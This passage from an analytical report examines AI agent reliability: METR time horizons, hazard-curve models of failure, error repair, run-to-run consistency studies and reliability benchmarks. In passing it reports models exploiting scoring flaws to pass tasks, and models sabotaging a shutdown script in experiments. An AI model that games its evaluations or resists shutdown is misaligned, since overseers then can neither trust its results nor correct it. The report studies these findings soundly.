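METR describes the Mythos result as "at least 16 hours" and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people that long. METR (2026) had already increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026. The Mythos model's 80% horizon, 3 hours and 6 minutes, is in a range where METR has more tasks, although the upper end of its interval is still four times the lower end.

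The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also depends on the choice of curve. In March 2026, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A steep curve implies that the model almost never fails very easy tasks, so even a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

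Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Errors in the estimated task lengths have a similar effect. When METR roughly corrected for these errors and kept its usual curve, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes and its 80% horizon was 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of six to one instead of ten to one.

The ratios are therefore a poor guide to which model is more dependable. METR tested several curves by predicting each model's results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and the version that gave every model the same slope predicted best. The choice of tasks matters even more. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because they included a handful of machine-learning tasks on which it had scored highly.

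Some models also pass tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Metavert reports that METR could not settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 for this reason. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted such runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

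METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Anyone who wants a figure has to extend a curve beyond the data, and the result depends on which curve they choose.

### A constant risk of failure

The simplest model of how success falls with task length comes from survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard, the chance of failing in the next moment after surviving so far. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has the same hazard in every minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a person would need to complete it.

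Ord's reasoning is that a long task contains many smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay:

$$p = 2^{-t/h} \qquad\text{so}\qquad t_p = h\,\frac{\ln(1/p)}{\ln 2}$$

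This gives an 80% horizon that is 0.223/0.693, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is 0.01005/0.693, or about 1/69, of the 50% horizon. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by roughly ten, so the 99.9% horizon is about 1/690 of the 50% horizon.

Ord compared the prediction with METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. The model's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. That ratio is 0.25 rather than the predicted 0.32, which he considered close enough given the noise. His curve has one parameter per model, while METR's has two, and by eye it fitted about as well. He had not compared the fits formally and called for someone to do so.

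The newer results fit Ord's constant-hazard model less well. A constant hazard implies that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon, and all six language models in the table have larger ratios. METR's usual curve exaggerates this ratio, but the corrected ratio for Opus 4.6 is still six, nearly twice Ord's prediction.

### A risk that falls with length

Gus Hamilton made a formal comparison in January 2026, using METR's data. He fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change as a task goes on. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

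$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^k} \qquad\text{so}\qquad t_p = h\left(\frac{\ln(1/p)}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/k}$$

If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for ageing machinery, and if k is below 1, it falls. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up his earlier hypothesis. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

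A falling hazard is good news for tasks longer than the 50% horizon, where an agent succeeds more often than the constant-hazard model predicts. It is bad news for shorter tasks. Ord puts the typical k at about 0.6, although estimates for some leading models are nearer 0.9. For a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50%, the curves give:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 3 h 52 min | 10 min |
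| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 3 h 24 min | 6.5 min |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 37 s |
| METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 h 10 min | 19 s |

A Weibull curve with k at 0.6 puts the 99% horizon at about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon. METR's log-logistic curve gives the shortest time here because its slope for Opus 4.6 is unusually shallow. When both curves are fitted to the same results, the Weibull is more pessimistic, and Ord puts its 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic one. The log-logistic fits METR's data slightly better, but not by enough to show which curve is right. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

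The difference also affects forecasts. In METR's data, the 50% horizon has recently doubled about every 129 days. If the shape of the curve stays the same, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 2.2 years after the 50% horizon does with a constant hazard, and about 3.6 years after with a k of 0.6.

Both types of curve also assume that tasks get harder for models in a regular way as they get longer for people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and re-estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, requiring a slightly higher success rate could shorten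 a horizon from half an hour to a few minutes.

Another problem with reading k as a fact about how agents work is that METR records whether an attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong. The analysis compares attempts at short tasks with attempts at different, longer ones, rather than following one agent through a task. Ord pointed out in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

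Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on one kind of task and 10 hours on another, and is tested on equal numbers of each. It succeeds on 56% of two-hour tasks. If the hazard were the same for all tasks, it would succeed on 31% of four-hour tasks and 10% of eight-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 41% and 29%, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind. The agent's hazard is constant on each kind of task, but someone who saw only the pooled results would infer that it became more dependable the longer it worked on a task.

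### People on the same tasks

People's success falls more slowly with task length than models' does. Ord noticed this in METR's original data, where people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. He wrote that a constant hazard would predict 6.25% at 12 hours. The correct prediction is 0.4%, because 12 hours is eight half-lives, so people depart from the constant-hazard model even further than he thought.

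Hamilton estimates that k is about 0.37 for people. The table shows how often a model and a group of people with the same 50% horizon would succeed at tasks of different lengths.

| Length of task | Constant hazard | Models (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the 50% horizon | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1/10 of it | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times as long | 6% | 20% | 31% |
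| 10 times as long | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

On this reading, people do better than models on very long tasks and worse on short ones. One possible explanation is that people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. Another is that METR's human curve combines people of different ability, while each model has its own curve. Pooling strong and weak people lowers k, just as pooling easy and hard tasks does, so some of the difference between 0.37 and 0.6 may come from pooling rather than from how individual people work.

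The human curve also shows the risk of extrapolating. With k at 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, it puts people's 99% horizon at less than a tenth of a second. That can't be right, because the nuclear operators described earlier leave out only about one step in 1,000 when they tick off a written list, and each step takes far longer than a tenth of a second. Since the Weibull curve fails so badly for people at 99%, there is little reason to trust the 37 seconds for a model as a measurement.

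A more direct comparison avoids high success rates altogether and asks at what length people start to do better than a model. If people have a 50% horizon h_H and slope β_H on METR's type of curve, and the model has h_M and β_M, the two curves cross at

$$t = \left(\frac{h_M^{\,\beta_M}}{h_H^{\,\beta_H}}\right)^{\frac{1}{\beta_M-\beta_H}}$$

METR's data gave people a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137 minutes. But GPT-5's curve was steeper, and the two crossed at 269 minutes, or about 4.5 hours. The approximate success rates were:

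| Length of task | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 66% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 17% |

The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 gave a crossing point of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. Its slope was almost the same as people's, and the exponent in the formula grows without limit as the two slopes approach each other. The result means only that Opus 4.5 did at least as well as METR's human baseline at every task length anyone could test.

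That conclusion depends on how good the human baseline is. METR gives little weight to its human success rates because the people it hired had weak incentives to succeed. People paid to help time tasks may give up on difficult ones that they would finish if the tasks were part of their job. If people with better incentives would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. Nobody has measured the 50% figure. Both calculations predate METR's March 2026 correction to its curves.

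Newer models have probably passed the existing human baseline by a wide margin. The early version of Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on tasks of around 16 hours, where the human curve is at 22%. But that baseline comes from contractors who had no prior familiarity with each problem and could give up on it. An employer considering an AI engineer would want a comparison with its current engineers.

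Failed human attempts also affect the horizons because METR uses only successful times to decide how long a task is, although someone who gave up after five hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, took failed attempts into account, which raised models' estimated horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The trend is therefore more secure than any single horizon, unless METR's human testers were systematically stronger on the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not check.

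### Mistakes that agents can repair

A small chance of error at each step compounds when any error ruins the whole task, as in the ten-step job described earlier. But an agent that writes faulty code can run it, read the error message and fix the code.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that an agent's work is either sound or faulty. At each step, sound work becomes faulty with probability e, and the agent finds and repairs existing faults with probability r. After n steps, the probability that the work is sound is

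$$\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

If e is 5% and r is 20%, the probability is 80% after both 20 and 100 steps. Without repairs, it would be 36% after 20 steps and 0.6% after 100. Success stops falling with length because new faults and repairs balance out, at a level that depends on the ratio of e to r.

Repair works only for mistakes that the agent can detect and undo. The agent can rewrite a faulty function but can't recall a payment or an email to the wrong customer. If one error in ten is irreversible, an agent that makes errors on 5% of steps will make at least one irreversible error in about 39% of 100-step tasks. Ord's original model still applies to irreversible errors.

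Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn they told the model which words to look up, and the model had to add the numbers to a running total. The task required no planning or specialist knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps. Accuracy per step still declined as the task went on.

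Part of the decline could have come from the growing length of the text. To separate this from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a controlled share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at a later turn. More errors in the history made models less accurate, even larger ones, except for models that reasoned before answering. Those models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn, more than 1,000 for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude Sonnet 4.

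Errors compound faster than Ord's constant-hazard model predicts for some systems and more slowly for others. In the adding task, a language model gets no error message, and a wrong total carries over to the next turn. Agents have more chances to notice a fault in METR's software tasks, which may be one reason their success falls more slowly with task length than Ord's model predicts.

### Less tidy work

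METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Agents also can't fix faults they have no way to notice, and real projects contain faults that no test reveals, such as a feature that works but isn't what the client wanted.

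*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. It puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The essay adjusts the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. By its calculation, benchmark-based estimates are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

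Those multiples compare real work with an extrapolation from a general capability score. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, and against that figure the gaps are about 21-fold and 12-fold. The essay also cites an estimate that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. At that rate, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would shrink to about 19 minutes of an expert's time, close to the OpenAI figure. Much of the apparent shortfall could therefore come from METR's choice of people to time. However, tenfold is the top of the estimated range, and the companies' own models may have been stronger than the early Mythos version.

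## Whether errors become more random as models grow

A model repeats a systematic error on every attempt at a task, while a random error comes and goes. Many errors fall in between, as when a model gives the same wrong answer on six attempts out of ten. Systematic and random errors cause users different problems.

Random errors are easier to catch than systematic ones. Suppose a model answers 10% of four-option questions wrongly, and a user asks it 100 questions twice each. If the errors are systematic, the same ten answers are wrong both times, so the two sets match and the user notices nothing. If the errors are random and spread evenly over the wrong options, the two answers differ on about 19 questions. The user has to check those, but the model repeats a wrong answer on only about one question in 300.

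Systematic errors are easier to handle once somebody has found them, as with the foreign-currency invoices. But finding them takes an answer key or an expert, and until then every copy of the model makes the same mistake. Retrying doesn't help with systematic errors, though it often fixes random ones if the first attempt hasn't already sent the payment.

If errors became more random as models grew, users could catch more of them by rerunning tasks, but would find it harder to know in advance which tasks not to give the model.

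### Disagreement as a warning

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested how well disagreement between runs predicts failure. Four models answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each answer depends on facts from two of ten supplied paragraphs. The models could search for titles, retrieve a text and submit an answer. Each model attempted each question ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total.

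Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions each model took in its ten runs at each question. A question was consistent for a model if the model took at most two different sequences, and inconsistent if it took four or more. The last column gives the share of each model's wrong majority answers that came from consistent questions. Mehta reports this share for Claude and Llama, and the figures for GPT-5 and Gemini follow from the paper's other results.

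| Model | Success rate | On consistent questions | On inconsistent questions | Wrong answers that were consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 32% |

All four models did worse when their runs took different paths. Much of the gap arises because hard questions make runs more likely both to diverge and to fail. For Claude, the link between divergence and failure disappeared once Mehta controlled for difficulty. A user who doesn't know which questions are hard can still treat divergence as a warning.

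Disagreement between a model's runs predicts failure better than the model's stated confidence does. Mehta measured both with AUROC, the probability that a measure rates a randomly chosen failure as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On 100 questions with five runs each, disagreement scored between 0.65 and 0.74 for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, while stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55.

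Users can act on the warning by running a question three times and accepting the answer only if all three match. This raised Claude's accuracy from 81.5% to 87.8%, but left 38% of the questions unanswered. GPT-5 and Llama reached similar accuracy. Gemini barely improved, from 72.2% to 73.4%, so more than a quarter of its unanimous answers were wrong. For Gemini, the number of action sequences was a much better warning than disagreement among its answers.

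Consistency was the weakest sign of a correct answer on hard questions. Mehta classed 36 questions as hard because the four models averaged less than 40% on them. Of the 144 pairings of a model with a hard question, 61 gave consistent results, and the scoring software marked 52 of those wrong. One person checked the 52 and judged that about 30% were only mismatches in wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 real errors in 61 consistent results. The failure rate is high partly because Mehta chose these questions for their low scores, but a user who trusted consistent results on them would have been wrong more often than right.

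*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines an error as self-consistent only if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further answers, sampled at temperature 0.5, all mean the same thing. The paper tested semantic entropy, which measures how far answers differ in meaning, as a way to detect errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that it had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The low figure follows almost directly from the definition, because 15 matching answers have zero semantic entropy, while some correct answers vary a little and so score higher.

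Althoubi also describes a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. On questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed, it was wrong 48% of the time. The figure is rough, because students on a course ran the tests and did not record the exact model version. Some of the agreement came from the model's tendency to choose options in certain positions in the list.

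In Mehta's table, the two most accurate models also have the largest share of consistent errors. This is the opposite of what we would expect if errors became more random as models improved. But four models from four companies are too few to show a trend, and two runs can follow the same path and still reach different answers.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

The best-known evidence that larger models make more random errors comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically, like a person who is "a hot mess". To measure this, they adapted the standard statistical split of error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its results around their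 average.

The split is easiest to follow in their coding experiment, where software tests the agent's program and each test either passes (1) or fails (0). The target is always 1. Suppose that a test passes on a share p of attempts. The error is the average squared distance from the target. It is 0 when the test passes and 1 when it fails, so it averages 1 − p. The average result is p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)². The results vary around that average with variance p(1 − p), and the two parts add up to the error:

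$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

If the test passes nine times out of ten, the error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias and 0.09 is variance. Hägele and colleagues add up the variance over all the questions in a set and divide it by the total error:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

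A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means that all its errors are random. The main results for multiple-choice questions use a version of the split based on logarithms, but a version based on squared distances showed similar patterns.

They took at least 30 samples per question. The frontier models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and they used the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families to study size. Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini were frontier models in the summer of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The tasks were:

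- multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge)
- the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified
- questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected
- a toy problem in which small networks, trained from scratch, had to imitate a program searching for the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers collected the 30 samples by putting ten different sets of worked examples before each question and sampling three answers with each set. (They left out the worked examples when they tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on GPQA.) Their variance therefore measures a mixture of consistency and robustness to changes in the prompt.

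### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that is random, rose with the length of reasoning in every setting where the researchers could calculate it. They sorted questions by how much text the model produced before answering, or by how many actions it took. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain this result. To check, the researchers split the 30 samples for each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were substantially more random.

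This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes random errors, because a model may reason for longer on attempts where it has already become confused. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the paper's experiments aren't enough to establish its conclusion.

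The effect of size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easy groups and stayed level or rose on the hardest group, though they describe the trend on the hardest group as noisy. Gemma 3 showed the same pattern, while Llama 3 showed no rise. In the toy problem, error-incoherence rose with size, but the largest of those networks had only about 5 million parameters.

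Error from both bias and variance shrank as models grew. On the hardest questions, bias shrank faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. The abstract's statement that larger models are "more incoherent" in several settings refers to this share, not to how often their answers change.

### A higher ratio from a steadier model

In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues re-examined the measure in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original study's code. This report adds the last column, which gives the share of pairs of answers that disagree.

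| Correct answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 22% |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 22% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 72% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 75% |

A model that is right eight times out of nine scores as completely incoherent, even though it nearly always gives the same answer. Its incoherence score is higher than that of a model that picks answers at random. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine varies just as much as the first model but scores 0.125.

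When each attempt gives a single letter, Graham and colleagues show that error-incoherence is roughly

$$\frac{\text{attempts that differ from the model's most common answer}}{\text{attempts that miss the correct answer}}$$

If the most common answer is correct, the top and bottom of the ratio include the same attempts, so the ratio is 1 however rare the errors are. If the most common answer is wrong, the bottom also includes all the attempts that gave that answer. The same happens with squared distances. In the coding example, a single test with success rate p has an error-incoherence of p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p. If the success rate rises from 50% to 90%, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while the chance that two attempts disagree falls from 50% to 18%.

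The same can happen over a whole set of questions. Suppose a small and a large model each answer 100 questions, and that on any one question a model makes at most one kind of mistake:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong in the same way | 50 | 5 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 50 (80% of the time) | 95 (95% of the time) |
| Average errors per run | 60 | 9.75 |
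| Random errors among them | 10 | 4.75 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Average chance that two attempts disagree | 16% | 9% |

The large model makes fewer random errors and changes its answers less often. But its error-incoherence is almost three times as high because it also makes far fewer systematic errors, which count only in the denominator of that measure.

To see whether this affected the published result, Graham and colleagues recalculated it from the original data for the hardest fifth of MMLU. Error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the study than for the smallest, as the original paper had found. But in all three families, four other measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest: the entropy of the answers, the chance that two attempts disagree, the share of attempts that differ from the model's most common answer (which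 they call the flip rate), and how often a model gets wrong a question it usually gets right (the lapse rate). The result was the same on GPQA.

The fall in these four measures shows that the larger models gave fewer conflicting answers on these questions. The measures also depend on accuracy, since a model that is nearly always right has little room to vary, so the fall doesn't show that larger models would be more consistent than smaller ones of equal accuracy. For someone deciding whether to delegate a task, though, how often a model gives conflicting answers matters more than how consistent it would be at equal accuracy.

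The objection weakens the finding about long reasoning much less. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer. Error-incoherence rose on those questions, even though lower accuracy tends to reduce it. Accuracy was also about the same in the shorter and longer halves of the samples.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by RobertM, had raised a similar objection in February 2026, months before Graham and colleagues published their results. It describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which makes almost no errors but has a very high error-incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the original paper, replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any goal such a model wrongly pursued would probably change from one run to the next. Hägele and colleagues also revised their work to use "error-incoherence"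 instead of "incoherence", and they explain in their summary that the term describes what errors look like rather than how often they occur. They now call its relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent".

### What the ratio still tells us

Error-incoherence remains useful for describing the errors that are left, and it gives an upper limit on how many of them a majority vote could remove. A vote over enough attempts will remove all the errors on a question if the model's most common answer is correct. Otherwise, it removes none and makes the occasional correct answer wrong too.

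The vote may fall far short of the ceiling. Suppose a model is right eight times out of nine on one question, and gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine on another. It makes nine errors in 18 attempts. Two of the 18 attempts differ from the most common answer to their question, so the error-incoherence is 2/9, or 22%. But a large vote would get the first question right and the second wrong every time, so half the answers would still be wrong. A model that guesses evenly among three options has a ratio of 0.94, and a vote wouldn't help it.

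### Turning reasoning on and off

Althoubi studied a different aspect of randomness, whether a model's wrong answers match each other. The experiment tested two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks, with eight attempts per question. Qwen3 can answer with or without reasoning, so Althoubi could switch reasoning on and off without changing the model's parameters. For each question with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers picked at random were the same.

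| Benchmark and model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics), 8B | 38% | 51% |
| MATH-500, 32B | 30% | 49% |
| GPQA Diamond (science), 8B | 65% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 61% | 74% |

The probability rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Models make fewer errors when they reason, so the two columns come from different sets of questions. To allow for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The probability still rose in all nine combinations with enough questions left.

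Althoubi's result does not necessarily contradict Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become more random as reasoning gets longer. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter. The studies also used different measures, which can rise together. If a model gives six right answers and the same wrong answer twice, error-incoherence is 1 because the model is usually right, and the probability that its wrong answers match is also 1.

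Reasoning reduced the share of questions that Qwen3 got right on fewer than half its attempts from 37% to 14%, averaged over the benchmarks. The remaining errors were harder for a user to detect by asking the same question twice, because the wrong answers were more likely to match.

### Variation that isn't a mistake

Graham and colleagues also question whether variation always shows that something is wrong with a model. They give two reasons why a perfectly coherent agent might change its answer. One is that an instruction may have two reasonable readings, and the agent may not follow the same one each time. In some experiments, models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task. Later work found that this largely stopped once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task. The models may have been resolving an unclear instruction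 in different ways rather than acting on a stable wish to survive.

The other reason is indifference, since an agent with no preference between two options still has to pick one if the test requires a choice. One study made models choose between saving the lives of people from different countries, and used how often they chose each country as a measure of their preferences. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

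In ordinary work, an agent that guesses at an unclear request will still sometimes do the wrong job. But the remedy may be a clearer request or an agent that asks questions, and a tester who reruns an ambiguous task will partly measure the quality of the instructions.

To exclude both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that either have a clear answer or involve high stakes. In one, a user who has had four beers and feels fine asks whether it is all right to drive home. In another, the user asks what tools the model has. Models could answer freely, so a model that always said it was unsure would count as consistent. Each model answered every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into groups, separating those that no single agent could sincerely hold together.

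The study covered 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-4o Mini to recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. When answers conflicted, most of them usually still agreed. The average spread was equivalent to 1.06 equally common positions per question.

The test can detect serious inconsistency. The researchers also gave it to versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on narrow sets of examples. When asked 20 times who it was, ordinary GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, while a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. That version averaged the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question.

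Some of the variation that other studies report in frontier models may therefore come from unclear or trivial questions. But even when questions were chosen to leave little reason for contradiction, the least consistent model contradicted itself at least once on 29% of them (about 51 questions).

Graham and colleagues are cautious about what the result proves. They had no independent test of whether their questions were free of ambiguity and indifference. Their idea of a clear-cut answer also overlaps with what companies train models to say, which may favour the frontier models. The grouping relied mainly on one model's judgement, although a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with it in 92% of cases on whether the answers contained a conflict. Twenty samples can also miss rare contradictions. A model that contradicts itself on 5% of attempts has a 36% chance of giving 20 matching answers.

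The test doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that repeated the same bad advice every time would get a perfect score. It also used single questions without tools, and most of the models had reasoning switched off. The results are therefore weak evidence about long tasks, where agents have many more chances to diverge.

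## Whether reliability improves with newer models, size and training

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared weaker and stronger models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The stronger models got more questions right, but they also gave plausible wrong answers where the weaker ones often avoided the question. Even the strongest made mistakes on questions that people find easy, so there was no level of difficulty below which a user could trust them. The stronger models' answers did depend less on how a question was worded.

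Those models are long out of date, and the paper was mostly about whether people can foresee errors, not whether repeated attempts agree. Two studies from 2026 ran newer models repeatedly and reached conclusions that look contradictory. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of progress have made models "only slightly more reliable", while Mikaelson and colleagues find the newest models much steadier than older ones.

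### Fifteen models and twelve scores

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models for the first version of their study, in February 2026, and 15 for the final one. The 15 range from early-2024 models such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 GAIA questions, which can require browsing the web and reading files, and the 26 audited airline tasks from τ-bench.

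The models attempted every task five times in the same words, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. They also attempted five rewordings of each task, written by GPT-4o. In other runs, tools failed with a probability of 20%, or returned the same data under different names and in different formats. After each attempt, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

The study turns the results into twelve scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better. For seven of these scores, the table gives the lowest and highest values among the 15 agents. The values come from the study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. No models have been added to the dashboard since the study's final version, so it has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or anything newer.

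| Score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Same result on repeated attempts | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same cost and effort on repeated attempts | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to failing tools | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed data formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |

The robustness scores are ratios of success rates, so a score of 0.76 means that an agent succeeded on reworded tasks about three-quarters as often as on the original ones. Most agents' success rates barely changed when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording lowered them more, mainly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to the same few actions, while a slightly different reading of a research question can lead an agent to a different web search, which then compounds the misunderstanding.

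The score for cost and effort is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation across attempts at the same task divided by the average. Scores of 0.68 to 0.81 therefore mean that an agent's use of money, time and tool calls typically varied by about 21% to 39% of its average.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but discrimination has not kept up. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always claims to be 70% sure is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check. Discrimination has risen in newer models on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated, and some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate of the 15 agents succeeded on 80.0% of attempts overall, but its discrimination was only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, so a user would have to check all its results.

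Some of the improvement in calibration may come from higher accuracy alone. The least accurate agent succeeded on 16.7% of attempts and had a calibration of 0.36, so its stated confidence was off by 64 percentage points on average. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence must have averaged about 81%. An agent with the same stated confidence that succeeded 80% of the time would look well calibrated even if it were no better at assessing its own limits. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because an agent with a success rate of 74.6% has a calibration of 0.93, while one with a similar rate of 79.1% has 0.81.

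### How much the overall score can tell us

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy rests largely on an overall score:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{consistency}+\text{predictability}+\text{robustness}}{3}$$

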